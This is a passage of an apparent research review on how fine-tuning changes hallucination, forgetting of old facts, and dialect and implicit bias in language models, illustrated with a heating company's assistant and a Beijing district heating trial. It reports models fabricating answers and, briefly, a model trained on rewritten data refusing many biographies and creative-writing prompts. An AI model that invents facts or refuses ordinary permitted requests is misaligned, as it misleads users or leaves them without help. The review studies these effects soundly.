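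Self-distillation reduced the drop in accuracy on held-out facts from about 15 points to about 2, leaving accuracy at 90.8%. The student model still learned 93.4% of the new facts, compared with 94.6% under ordinary fine-tuning. Methods that restrict the weights instead of the output did much less to prevent the drop. With LoRA, held-out accuracy was 83.4% at best, so LoRA does not guarantee that a model keeps its old knowledge.

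The probabilities of plausible rival answers seem to matter most. Kaplan and colleagues repeated the training with a penalty on only the teacher's 76 most likely tokens, and the protection was nearly as good. A penalty on 76 random tokens gave no protection.

They also tried the method on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general dataset of instructions and responses that contains facts only incidentally. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on known facts from about 82% to 79.5%, while self-distillation raised it to 85.2%. This test supports the laboratory result only weakly, because it had just 229 questions and the drop under ordinary fine-tuning amounts to about six answers.

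Other teams' results are less impressive. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on medical exam questions and tested them on general trivia. Accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 65.0% to 44.0%. A related form of self-distillation, which compared teacher and student on Wikipedia text, raised it only to 51.6%, and ordinary training on the same text lowered it further, to 32.9%. Companies that mix general text into their training data to protect old abilities could therefore make the losses worse, though question-and-answer examples like those in the Beijing district heating project may work better than encyclopedia text.

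In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) put the correct answer in the teacher's prompt. For one 4-billion-weight base model learning to use software tools, this improved accuracy on the new task more than it reduced forgetting. Accuracy on the new task was 71.1%, compared with 62.9% under ordinary fine-tuning. The average score on five general tests fell from 62.0% before training to 57.7%, compared with 57.0% under ordinary fine-tuning.

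### Whether the old facts are gone

A model that gives a wrong answer after fine-tuning may still retain the fact. Chen and colleagues examined 300 trivia questions that Llama had answered correctly before medical training and incorrectly afterwards. In 77.3% of them, the automatic marking had rejected the answer because of its format or length. When the prompt included four worked examples, Llama answered 90% of the 300 correctly.

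This explains less of Kaplan and colleagues' result, because their training and test questions had the same short format and training only on known facts caused no such loss. But their measurements don't establish that the facts were erased, and the researchers accept that some may only have become harder to retrieve.

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained small models on invented biographies, then only on new ones. In one setup, recall of some old facts collapsed early, partly returned as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined. The old biographies never reappeared in training, so the facts that came back must have stayed in the weights while the model couldn't recall them. The later decline came from a different process, in which changes to individual facts built up. A company that tests its model at only one point in training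 could therefore mistake a temporary loss of recall for a permanent one, or the reverse.

### Guessing, limited capacity or interference

Kaplan and colleagues compare three explanations for the loss of old facts.

One explanation is that the model learns to guess. Fine-tuning rewards it for answering every question, including those it knows nothing about, and it then also guesses on questions it could have answered correctly. If this is right, unknown facts should do similar harm whatever their subject.

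Another possibility is that the model's weights can hold only so many facts, so new ones replace old ones. In that case, the damage should grow with the number of new facts and affect all kinds of old facts about equally.

The third explanation is interference. A network stores similar things in overlapping ways, so training it on facts about one town also shifts its answers about towns with similar names. If interference is the cause, the new errors should mainly affect old facts that resemble the new ones.

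To tell these apart, the team taught the model invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The questions and the kinds of answer were otherwise the same, and the model learned all the new facts in both cases.

Accuracy on real places fell by 38 or 39 points with a million name-like places, but by only about 4 points with a million random identifiers. The drop was no larger with fewer identifiers. This is strong evidence against limited capacity as the cause, because a million facts should take up about the same capacity with either kind of label.

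The team then made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like label with pieces of random identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal representations of the invented places were to those of real cities, on a scale where 1 means the representations point in the same direction. They then taught the model 10,000 facts for each kind of name.

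| Kind of label | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on real places |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The damage rose steadily with similarity, as the interference explanation predicts. Kaplan and colleagues also offer a simple model of why. Each subject has a vector, called its key, and learning a new fact changes the score of a possible answer for an old subject by roughly

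learning rate × effect on that answer × overlap between the new and old keys.

Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also makes the model slightly more likely to answer "Greece" for Milan. One such change has no visible effect, but after enough of them "Greece" can become more likely than "Italy". For firmly known facts, the correct answer starts further ahead, which fits the finding that "maybe known" facts degraded more.

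The interference model is only a rough guide. It treats total interference as dependent on the number of new facts times their average squared overlap with the old fact. If the similarity scores in the table were the overlaps, a million random identifiers would give a total of at least 1,000,000 × 0.45², or about 200,000. The total for 10,000 name-like places can't exceed 10,000, because no overlap is larger than 1. The random identifiers should then do far more damage than the name-like places, but in the experiment they did less than half as much. The scores probably include some similarity that all the representations share and that causes little interference. Kaplan and colleagues describe their account as qualitative, and the experimental results don't depend on it.

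The experiment is stronger evidence against a general habit of guessing than against a selective one. A model might learn to guess only when a name looks like a place name, which would also produce more errors for name-like labels. Measurements inside the model favour interference as the explanation. The representations of real places moved about 11% from their original direction after training on name-like places, but only about 5% after training on random identifiers or with self-distillation. However, this shows only that the movement and the errors were correlated.

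How new facts connect to old ones may matter too. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) finds that updates involving highly connected entities disturb neighbouring facts more. It defines popularity by how many other facts refer to the answer. Kaplan and colleagues found that the kind of answer made little difference, but they compared real country names with invented ones and did not vary how many other facts were linked to each answer.

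Interference would be a problem for the heating company. A new boiler's fault codes look very similar to those of older models, so learning them could disturb the facts that customers ask about most. These experiments didn't test fault codes, but they did test place names, and in both cases new labels are built from the same pieces as old ones, which seems to be what matters.

### How the damage spreads between questions

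Hallucinations caused by training on new facts can also spread through the wording of questions. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university subject and a university. They taught a small Qwen model about 2,000 of them through continued pretraining. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of these people and used the other half for testing. They used the remaining 1,000 people as a source of facts that the model had never seen.

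Replacing the training examples for one attribute, such as birth year, with facts about the unseen people lowered accuracy on that attribute from 54% to 25% on average. Accuracy on the other three attributes fell much less, perhaps because the training data still contained known facts about them. Accuracy on a separate set of real-world questions fell from 19.9% to about 16.4%.

The mix within each attribute mattered more than the overall share of new facts. Accuracy fell slowly as the share of unknown people in the birth-year questions rose, provided some known people were included, but even a small number of these questions did severe damage if all of them concerned unknown people. A company that adds a new category of question with no familiar examples may therefore do more harm than the size of the addition suggests.

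In another experiment, Dang and colleagues trained the model on reasoning questions about unknown people, such as whether someone's birth year is odd. Accuracy fell by 25.6% on average on the same task, by 16.6% on questions with similar wording but a different meaning, such as whether the year is even, and by 6.7% on questions with the same meaning in different words. The drop therefore depended more on shared wording than on shared meaning, which resembles Kaplan and colleagues' finding about names built from familiar pieces.

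Dang and colleagues found that after training on new facts, the model attended less to the person's name in the question, and that penalizing changes to the attention layers' output reduced the errors. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, however, the damage was just as large when the attention layers were frozen. Both findings can be right, because attention depends on the output of earlier layers, so training the feed-forward layers can change where the model attends even when the attention layers are frozen.

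Dang and colleagues also propose a simple remedy, ending the training with some known facts. When known facts made up 20% of the data and came last, accuracy was close to that of a model trained on known facts alone. Mixing the same examples in at random worked less well. The method helped even with attributes that the final examples didn't cover, so it wasn't just refreshing particular kinds of fact.

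Continued pretraining on the new facts also did harm, though the harm was modest with a small amount of data. With ten times as much data, accuracy on birth years was 81.7% when all the facts were known and 13.0% when the birth years were new. Dang and colleagues attribute the greater harm to the larger number of weight updates.

### Training only on what the model knows

These experiments used short questions with one right answer. An assistant's training data consists mostly of longer responses, which can mix claims the base model has already learned with claims it hasn't. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) took 3,468 responses from a public dataset of conversations and removed the claims that the base model hadn't learned.

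The Recall Rewrite method uses a second model to split each response into separate claims and write five questions about each factual claim. The base model answers each question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two of the questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it. The second model then rewrites the response without the unknown claims, or turns it into a refusal if too little is left. For Qwen3-4B-Base, 79.4% of the factual claims counted as known.

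The team fine-tuned one copy of that base model on the original responses and another on the rewritten ones, then asked both for biographies of 500 people. Wikipedia supported 36.0% of the claims in the first model's biographies and 56.2% in the second's, and unsupported claims fell from roughly 9,000 to 2,000. But the rewritten data mostly made the model more cautious rather than better informed. The second model made about half as many supported claims as the first and refused to write 252 of the 500 biographies, whereas the first refused only 4.

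Another experiment varied only the share of known claims in the training responses. All three versions had the same prompts and the same 302 refusals.

| Known share of factual claims in training | Biographies refused | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

This is good evidence that unknown claims in the training data cause fabrication, although the responses with no known claims were also somewhat shorter. Training data with half its claims unknown led to almost as much fabrication as data with all of them unknown, so a company that removes only some of the unknown claims may gain little.

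Kang and colleagues' experiment with "I don't know" labels suggests a reason. When the training answers contain only claims the model knows, a lack of knowledge reliably goes with a refusal, and the model can learn that connection. If other training examples answer confidently about things the model doesn't know, the connection is no longer reliable, even with the same number of refusals.

The model trained on rewritten responses was sometimes too cautious. On a separate test of following instructions, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing.

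### Two kinds of error

Most of these results don't conflict, because they concern different errors. Kaplan's and Dang's teams mainly measured wrong answers to questions that the model could once answer. Kang's team studied what a model does when it never knew the answer, and Becker's biographies include many people a small model knows very little about. Interference is a good explanation for the first kind of error. Learned guessing fits the second kind better, since there is no old fact to disturb.

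Researchers still disagree about why models that are taught new facts start getting old ones wrong. Gekhman and colleagues took the spread of errors to unrelated kinds of question as a sign that the model had learned to answer without any basis. Kaplan and colleagues, who include Gekhman, now see interference as a main cause. But the held-out questions in their main experiment were of the same kinds as the training questions, so the experiment doesn't directly explain the spread to unrelated kinds. Shared wording might explain that spread, as in Dang's experiments, and so might a mild habit of guessing on top of the interference.

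Recall Rewrite would delete the new boiler's fault codes from the heating company's training data, because the base model hasn't learned them. Self-distillation would instead let the model learn the codes and retain most of what it had learned about older boilers. But it keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself, so if that version gives made-up meanings for codes that weren't in its training data, the new one probably will too. The company would have to train the model separately to abstain, for example with "I don't know" answers to questions about codes that appear in no manual. None of these experiments combined the two approaches.

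## Whether fine-tuning removes the flaws or hides them

Suppose the heating company trains its assistant to answer "I don't know" about fault codes that aren't in any manual, and the assistant then passes every test. The training may have removed the tendency to invent meanings for codes or only hidden it behind a refusal, and the test scores would be the same either way.

The training may also have been too narrow. If every training example was a code typed on its own, the assistant may still invent a meaning when a customer mentions a half-remembered code in the middle of a long complaint. In that situation, the training would have left the flaw unchanged rather than hidden it.

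Some researchers look inside the model to tell these cases apart, as Gupta and colleagues did when they searched base models for early signs of cue-following. Others use indirect tests that raise a subject without triggering the careful answers the model learned in post-training.

### Neurons that predict false answers

Each feed-forward layer of a language model contains thousands of neurons. A neuron computes one number, its activation, which sets how much it adds to the layer's output. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) searched six assistant models for neurons that contribute more to false answers than to true ones.

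They asked each model trivia questions ten times over. They kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without declining to answer. For every neuron, they then calculated

contribution = ‖output from this neuron‖ / ‖output of the whole layer‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector, and averaged the result over the words that stated the answer. They used these averages to train a classifier that predicts whether an answer is false. The classifier gives each neuron a weight, and a penalty on the total size of the weights pushes most of them to exactly zero. Gao and colleagues call the neurons that keep a positive weight H-neurons. These made up between 1 and 35 of every 100,000 neurons, depending on the model, which is well under 0.1%.

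For comparison, the team trained classifiers on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The table shows how often each classifier was right about new answers to trivia questions and to questions about things that don't exist, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap". Half the trivia answers were false, so guessing would score 50% on them.

| Assistant model | Trivia, random neurons | Trivia, H-neurons | Invented things, random neurons | Invented things, H-neurons |
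|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral 7B | 61.7% | 78.4% | 80.9% | 91.1% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 61.1% | 81.0% | 57.4% | 86.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.0% | 76.9% | 56.9% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 65.2% | 83.6% | 58.2% | 95.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.1% | 70.1% | 50.6% | 43.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.4% | 82.7% | 69.6% | 96.7% |

The H-neurons did clearly better than random neurons on trivia in every model. They also did better on biomedical questions, although the team had selected them using only trivia. But in Llama 3.1 8B they did worse than random neurons on questions about invented things, so the paper's claim that H-neurons did better in every model and setting is wrong. A heating company that used a detector based on H-neurons would therefore have to test it on made-up fault codes, however well it did on trivia.

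Gao and colleagues then applied the same classifiers, without retraining, to the base versions of the six models. Post-training shifts overall activation levels, so they measured the chance that a false answer gets a higher score than a true one. All six base models beat the 0.5 expected from guessing on all three sets of real questions, and the Mistral models scored above 0.86 on trivia. This is good evidence that much of the signal existed before post-training. However, they compared the base models only with guessing, which is a weak test because even random neurons beat guessing on trivia in the assistants.

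They also ranked all of a model's neurons by how much instruction tuning had changed their weights, from 0 for the most changed to 1 for the least. A random group would average about 0.5. The H-neurons averaged about 0.97 in Mistral Small, so they had changed far less than most. In the Gemma and Llama models, the reported averages were only "above 0.58", so the H-neurons there may have changed just slightly less than usual.

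Gao and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning largely preserves the circuits behind hallucination. The rankings are weaker evidence for this than the tests on base models. The rankings are relative, so they don't show how much any neuron changed in absolute terms. They also leave out the gate weights, which help determine when a neuron is active. And a neuron whose own weights stay fixed can still behave differently if its inputs from earlier layers change.

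### Whether the neurons cause the errors

A neuron's activation can predict an error without causing it, so researchers test for a causal role by changing the activation and checking whether the answers change. When Gao and colleagues amplified the H-neurons, the models generally became more likely to accept false premises, misleading passages and unfounded objections, and to comply with harmful requests.

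That result suggests some causal influence, but an independent test casts doubt on the idea that a few special neurons cause hallucination. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in the Gemma 3 4B assistant and in MedGemma 4B, a medical version of it, and also found small sets of neurons that predicted false answers. For Gemma, a false answer scored higher than a true one with probability 0.97 on biomedical questions, 0.81 on trivia and 0.63 on questions from web searches.

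However, the classifier's choice of neurons was partly arbitrary. When two neurons rise and fall together, the classifier's penalty tends to make it keep one and drop the other, although either would do. Of the 22 neurons it selected across the three Gemma tests, 19 were strongly correlated with at least one neuron it left out. Resampling the training data also changed the selection considerably. Deleting the few neurons found by one search would probably leave many others that carry much the same signal.

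Switching the neurons off lowered Gemma's trivia score from 49.6% to 47.2%. Switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so more than half the drop had nothing to do with which neurons were chosen. Cavus and colleagues report a statistically significant effect, but they compared the altered model with the original, not with the version that had random neurons switched off.

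This doesn't rule out a causal role. The scoring counted refusals as wrong, so a model that made up fewer answers and refused more often could also have scored lower. Cavus and colleagues didn't check whether switching the neurons off had damaged the model's other abilities.

Cavus and colleagues found that three of the nine neurons selected for Gemma on trivia were also among the seven selected for MedGemma on biomedical questions. With 348,160 neurons to choose from, such an overlap would almost never occur by chance. Part of the signal therefore seems to have survived specialist training, although the researchers did not test base models.

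### Familiar names and the default refusal

If a base model already contains signals about what it knows, post-training could use them to teach it when to decline. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found evidence of this in Google's Gemma 2 models. The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

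They then examined the models with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that break a model's activations down into simpler parts. An autoencoder rewrites the long list of activations at one point in the text as

activations ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*,

where each *d* is a fixed direction, each *a* is the strength of that direction, and *b* is a constant. Training keeps most of the strengths at zero, so each direction that remains, called a feature, often has a recognisable meaning. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature was active on known names such as "Michael Jordan" and another on unfamiliar ones such as "Michael Joordan". The two features also separated the film *12 Angry Men* from the non-existent *20 Angry Men*.

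Ferrando and colleagues used published autoencoders trained on the base model, but the features these revealed also controlled refusals in the assistant version. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, the assistant declined nearly all of 100 questions about names it didn't know. When they altered the weights so that the model could no longer use that feature, it declined far fewer. In one example, the assistant normally declined a question about a made-up player called Wilson Brown, but invented an answer when they strengthened the known-name feature.

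The researchers also traced part of the mechanism. Some attention heads fetch facts about a name and bring them to the place where the model writes its answer. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made these heads attend less to the name.

Ferrando and colleagues conclude that post-training "has repurposed this existing mechanism". Their experiment is stronger evidence for this than a correlation would be, because they changed the feature and the assistant's behaviour changed with it, and they used random features as a control. But their change to the feature was very large, about twice the size of the activations, and the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

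*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), traced how groups of features affect one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a commercial assistant, and found a related arrangement. As VentureBeat describes the findings, the assistant declines to answer by default, and features for familiar subjects switch off this default. If a name is familiar enough to switch off the refusal but the model lacks the particular fact, it may make up an answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku had already been through post-training, so the Gemma experiment is better evidence about when such features form.

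On this account, post-training adds a refusal without removing the base model's ability to fabricate. If that's right, an assistant should be more likely to invent a meaning for a non-existent fault code, instead of refusing, when the customer names a well-known boiler than when they name one that wasn't in its training data. These studies didn't test that, but the heating company easily could by pairing the same made-up codes with well-known and obscure boilers.

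The company's own fine-tuning might weaken the refusal too, through the learned guessing that Kang and colleagues studied rather than through interference between facts.

Assistants also contain signals about whether their answers are right that they don't fully use. Among questions that assistants had answered rather than declined, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature whose strength just before the answer differed between right and wrong answers. In an earlier Gemma model with 2 billion weights, the feature could tell a randomly chosen right answer from a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time. It was also active on ordinary text about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. Better post-training might teach assistants to decline more often when this signal is strong, although at 73% it would also block some correct answers.

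### Prejudice triggered by dialect

Most of the evidence on social bias comes from indirect tests. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 models, including versions of GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all now long out of date. The researchers gave the models short texts in African American English or Standardized American English and asked about the people who wrote them, without mentioning race. One text began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its counterpart began "I am so happy".

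"AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect" compared how strongly language models linked African American English and Standard American English to adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy". The adjectives came from a series of studies of American stereotypes, the first done in 1933. Those that the models linked most strongly to African American English were more negative than those that people had chosen for African Americans in any of the studies. When the prompts named African Americans directly, the models' associations were much more positive.

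Hofmann and colleagues studied the effect of human-feedback training by comparing GPT-3, which had none, with GPT-3.5. The table shows the average favourability of the top adjectives on a scale from −2 to 2.

| How the prompt indicated the group | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| By naming African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| By dialect alone | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The improvement for named groups was statistically significant, but the small change for dialect was not. Hofmann and colleagues say the training obscures racism that remains at a deeper level, but they also note that common human-feedback datasets had no examples that taught models to treat the two dialects equally. Training that was too narrow therefore explains the results at least as well as training that hid a prejudice. The comparison used only nine prompts, so it could have missed a moderate change. GPT-3.5 may also have differed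 from GPT-3 in ways apart from this training.

Dialect also affected decisions in made-up trials. The only evidence was a text the defendant had supposedly written, and the models convicted in 68.7% of cases when it was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in Standardized American English. When the prompt said the defendant was guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with Standardized American English. These scenarios are artificial, but they show that the prejudice can affect the models' decisions as well as their choice of adjectives. Other dialects and deliberately garbled text did not produce the same pattern, so a general bias against non-standard writing probably doesn't explain it.

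The heating company could run a similar test by sending its assistant the same complaint in two dialects and comparing the appointments or payment plans it offers. Testing only with prompts that name racial groups would have missed most of what Hofmann and colleagues found.

### From word associations to decisions

A second indirect method adapts the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to measure how quickly people pair social groups with other ideas. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, asked eight assistants to assign each word in a list to one of two groups. If half the words fit group A's stereotype and half fit group B's, the score is

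bias = (share of A's words that fit A's stereotype) + (share of B's words that fit B's stereotype) − 1.

In one trial, GPT-4 assigned seven school subjects to girls, five of them in the humanities, and seven to boys, five of them in the sciences. The bias score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43, where 0 means no bias and 1 means that every word went to the group the stereotype links it with. In another trial, GPT-4 assigned all eight unpleasant words to "black" and all eight pleasant words to "white", for a score of 1. Yet it had correctly answered 98% of the ambiguous questions on a standard bias test by saying that there was not enough information.

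Bai and colleagues found biased associations across the eight assistants for 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. They tested no base models, so their results can't show whether post-training hid the associations, did not affect them or created them. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) cites later evidence that explicit and implicit bias often diverge, and that reducing explicit bias may not affect implicit bias.

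The word test matters to a company only if it predicts what the assistant will do for customers, so Bai and colleagues also gave the assistants decisions to make. For example, the assistants chose which member of a couple should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. Their choices were also biased, though less strongly than their answers in the word test.

In GPT-4, a one-point rise in the word score multiplied the odds of a biased decision by 2.68. If the chance of a biased decision was 50% at a score of 0, it would be 73% at a score of 1. But the researchers put both tasks in the same prompt, so GPT-4 had already written its word pairings when it made the decision, and may simply have continued the pattern. Using separate conversations would have been a better test.

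GPT-4 also showed less bias when it judged one person at a time and answered yes or no than when it had to divide two roles between two people. A heating company might therefore find little bias when its assistant assesses each customer separately, and more when the assistant has to decide which of two customers gets the earlier appointment. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that researchers dispute how well implicit tests predict behaviour, in people as well as in models. They recommend using the test to find areas that need a closer look.

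### When "black" is read as a colour

A follow-up study, *Aligned but Blind* (2025), does compare a base model with its assistant. Sun, Mao and colleagues, including Bai, wrote 9,232 prompts for the Llama 3 models. Some asked how far the model agreed with a stereotype, such as a link between "black" and "revolver", and others asked it to pair the words itself. The table gives the share of biased responses from the version with 70 billion weights.

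| Test | No bias | Base | Assistant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agrees with a stated stereotype | 0% | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Pairs "black" with the negative word | 50% | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Post-training nearly eliminated the open agreement but made the word pairings much more biased. If it had only hidden an existing bias, the word pairings should have stayed about as biased as before. However, some of the increase may come from the test format, as in Gupta and colleagues' experiment. If the base model answered haphazardly, its score would be closer to 50% even if it had the same association as the fine-tuned model.

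Sun and colleagues suggest that the assistant treats "black" and "white" in the word test as colours, so it never applies its trained caution about race. When they made clear that the words were colours, the assistant's score was 93.6%, almost the same as before. When they replaced the words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the score fell to 38.5%, below the 50% that would indicate no bias. These results make it less certain that the original score measured racial bias, since English has many phrases in which black is bad and white is good. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased if a reader could plausibly take it as racial, whatever its cause.

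Using the smaller Llama 3 8B models, they then copied the activations for "black" and "white" from the word test into a new prompt, where the model had to choose whether a missing word referred to race or colour. The model favoured colour when the activations came from the assistant, but showed almost no preference when they came from the base model. When the activations came from names, the assistant strongly favoured race, so it could still represent race when the context was clear.

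The researchers also tried to make the 8B assistant treat "black" and "white" as racial terms. Replacing its activations with ones from the phrase "Race: black and white" cut biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning with LoRA on 431 examples that used the words in a racial sense cut them to 42.4%. Training only the first 20 of the 32 layers worked just as well and also reduced agreement with stated stereotypes from 61.1% to 11.5%.

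The change in activations is better evidence for Sun and colleagues' explanation than the LoRA training, because it taught the model nothing new. The LoRA examples often described racial disparities, so they may have taught the model a new way to respond rather than triggered caution it already had. The 8B assistant is also poorly suited to studying bias hidden by post-training, because it openly agreed with 61.1% of the stereotypes.

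### What evidence of removal would look like

Some biases seem to weaken in post-training. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models clearly favoured their own group and disparaged others, but only some of the post-trained models did. Trained politeness may mask bias less easily in sentence completion than in answers to direct questions, because the task doesn't call for an opinion about a group, but it still measures only what a model writes.

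Trying to bring the flaw back is a stronger test of removal. Researchers can change the wording or dialect of prompts, strengthen or block the relevant features, or fine-tune the model on a small amount of unrelated text. If the flaw returns easily, the earlier training probably only suppressed it. If many different attempts fail, removal becomes more likely, though no finite set of tests can prove it. The heating company rents its assistant through a developer's service, so it can't alter the model's activations, but it can vary the wording of prompts and repeat its bias and fabrication tests after each round of its own fine-tuning.

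## Trials of fine-tuning on company and specialist documents

Beijing District Heating Group built its model, Wnuan, by training the assistant model Qwen3-32B on question-and-answer pairs based on about 5,500 of the group's files, including policies, technical standards and operating procedures. Shi and colleagues tested the model before training and after each stage.

### The district heating trial

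The group's staff wrote 707 test questions about the company's work, and the models answered them closed-book. Two other language models compared each answer with a reference answer and marked it correct, partly correct or incorrect, and a third voted when they disagreed. The main score counts both correct and partly correct answers as acceptable. Shi and colleagues also report the share of answers that contain hallucinations, which they define as unsupported facts.

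| Model | Acceptable | Fully correct | Contains unsupported facts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-32B, before company training | 52.8% | 28% | 65.9% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 80.1% | 46% | 33.7% |
| After reward training | 91.5% | 65% | 15.7% |

The "fully correct" column follows from two other scores in the paper. A fully correct answer earns 1 mark, a partly correct one earns half a mark, and both count as acceptable, so the fully correct share is twice the average mark minus the acceptable share. For the final model, that is 2 × 78.4 − 91.5, or about 65%. Roughly a quarter of its answers were only partly correct, which could matter a lot if the missing part is a step in a shutdown procedure.

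The final model hallucinated less than a quarter as often as the starting model. This is good evidence against the simplest inheritance claim, that a flaw persists at about the same rate after adaptation. But much of the improvement probably came from giving Qwen3-32B facts it lacked, which is different from teaching a model not to invent facts when it lacks them. Every test question had an answer in the company's documents, so the trial didn't test how Wnuan responds to questions about a procedure that doesn't exist. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Llama 3.1 assistant became more confident after learning new facts and seldom declined to answer.

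The choice of starting model also seems to matter. Six other assistants answered the same questions without training on the company's documents, and between 34% and 43% of their answers contained unsupported facts. The best of them, GPT-5.4, answered acceptably 67.8% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning therefore lowered Qwen3-32B's hallucination rate only to about the level of these assistants, although the fine-tuned model gave many more acceptable answers. The comparison is rough because the assistants ran under different settings.

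### How far to trust the scores

One of the company's experts marked a sample of answers from the model after supervised fine-tuning. The expert agreed with the automatic judges on whether an answer was acceptable in 90.5% of 147 cases. The judges were much less reliable at spotting unsupported facts. They caught only 66% of the answers in which the expert found some (the recall), and 87% of the answers they flagged deserved it (the precision). A rough correction is

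true rate ≈ flagged rate × precision / recall.

For the fine-tuned model, this gives 33.7% × 0.87 / 0.66, or about 44%. The correction is approximate because the expert's sample, unlike the full test, contained equal numbers of correct, partly correct and incorrect answers. The final model's true rate may also be well above 15.7%, but the amount is unknown because the expert didn't mark its answers.

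The test questions were also very close to the training questions. An early pool of training questions contained exact matches for 698 of the 707 test questions. This is surprising because Shi and colleagues say staff wrote the test independently of the automated process that produced the training data. The team removed the exact matches, but 458 test questions still had a training question with a similarity of at least 0.90, on a scale where 1 means a language model represents the two identically. The trial therefore shows that Wnuan can answer questions much like those it was trained on, but not how it would handle new documents or whether the method would work as well at another company.

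A second study from the same laboratory found a smaller gain. In *Inject, Align, Recover*, Kou, Shi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 14,258 question-and-answer pairs from a public document collection. Acceptable answers to held-out questions rose 9.2 points, from 47.2% to 56.4%, compared with 27 points in the Beijing project. The Beijing training set had more than 15 times as many pairs and came from a single company, so either the amount of data or its narrower subject could explain the difference.

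### Errors that remained

Reward training corrected 101 answers that had been unacceptable after supervised fine-tuning, but it made 20 acceptable answers unacceptable. The remaining errors often involved exact numbers, dates, responsible departments, document names, complete lists and conditions attached to a rule. Shi and colleagues found these patterns by reading the answers, and they don't say how common each one was.

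Most of these details resemble the arbitrary facts in Kalai and colleagues' theorem. A model can learn why a heating network needs a pressure limit, but it still has to memorise the number. For the heating company, an assistant that explains a fault well but gives the wrong pressure could be worse than one that answers clumsily and sends the customer to the manual.

Another round of reward training, concentrated on questions the model had got wrong, didn't fix the problem. The share of answers with unsupported facts rose from 15.7% to 20.9%, while the main score, the share of acceptable answers, stayed at about 91%. The company would have missed the rise if it had tracked only the main score.

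### The cost in other abilities

Company training also made the model worse at following instructions. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. The model's score fell from 88.8% to 86.5% after supervised fine-tuning and to 80.0% after reward training. Its scores on two general knowledge tests, one in English and one in Chinese, were three to four points lower by the end of training. The heating company should therefore check whether its assistant still follows its standing instructions after fine-tuning.

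Mixing general examples into the company data may have limited the damage. The fine-tuned model scored 79.0% on IFEval without them and 86.5% with the mixture the team chose, which had about one general example for every two company examples. That mixture lowered the share of acceptable answers by about two points. But when the team doubled the number of general examples, the IFEval score fell to 80.0%. The team had chosen the mixture with the best average on the general tests, so part of its advantage may be luck.

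The losses were much larger in Kou and colleagues' experiment, where ordinary fine-tuning cut Qwen3-32B's IFEval score from 87.5% to 58.5% and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 74.8% to 44.0%. Some of the MMLU drop may not be lost knowledge, since a smaller Qwen model fell to 8.8%, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The test limited answers to ten tokens, so a model that has learned to reply in full sentences may be cut off before it names an option.

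Kou and colleagues recovered some of these abilities by merging the fine-tuned model with the original. The simplest version of merging is

merged weights = original weights + λ × (fine-tuned weights − original weights).

The result is the original model at λ = 0, the fine-tuned model at λ = 1, and a model with each weight halfway between the two at λ = 0.5. For the 32-billion-weight model, the team used a variant that keeps only the larger changes. They also trained the model to reconstruct the documents before training it on questions. The merged model gave 62.8% acceptable answers, better than ordinary fine-tuning, and its MMLU score returned to 74.5%, but its IFEval score recovered only to 67.0%. Merging takes little computation because it needs no further training, though the company would still have to test several mixtures.

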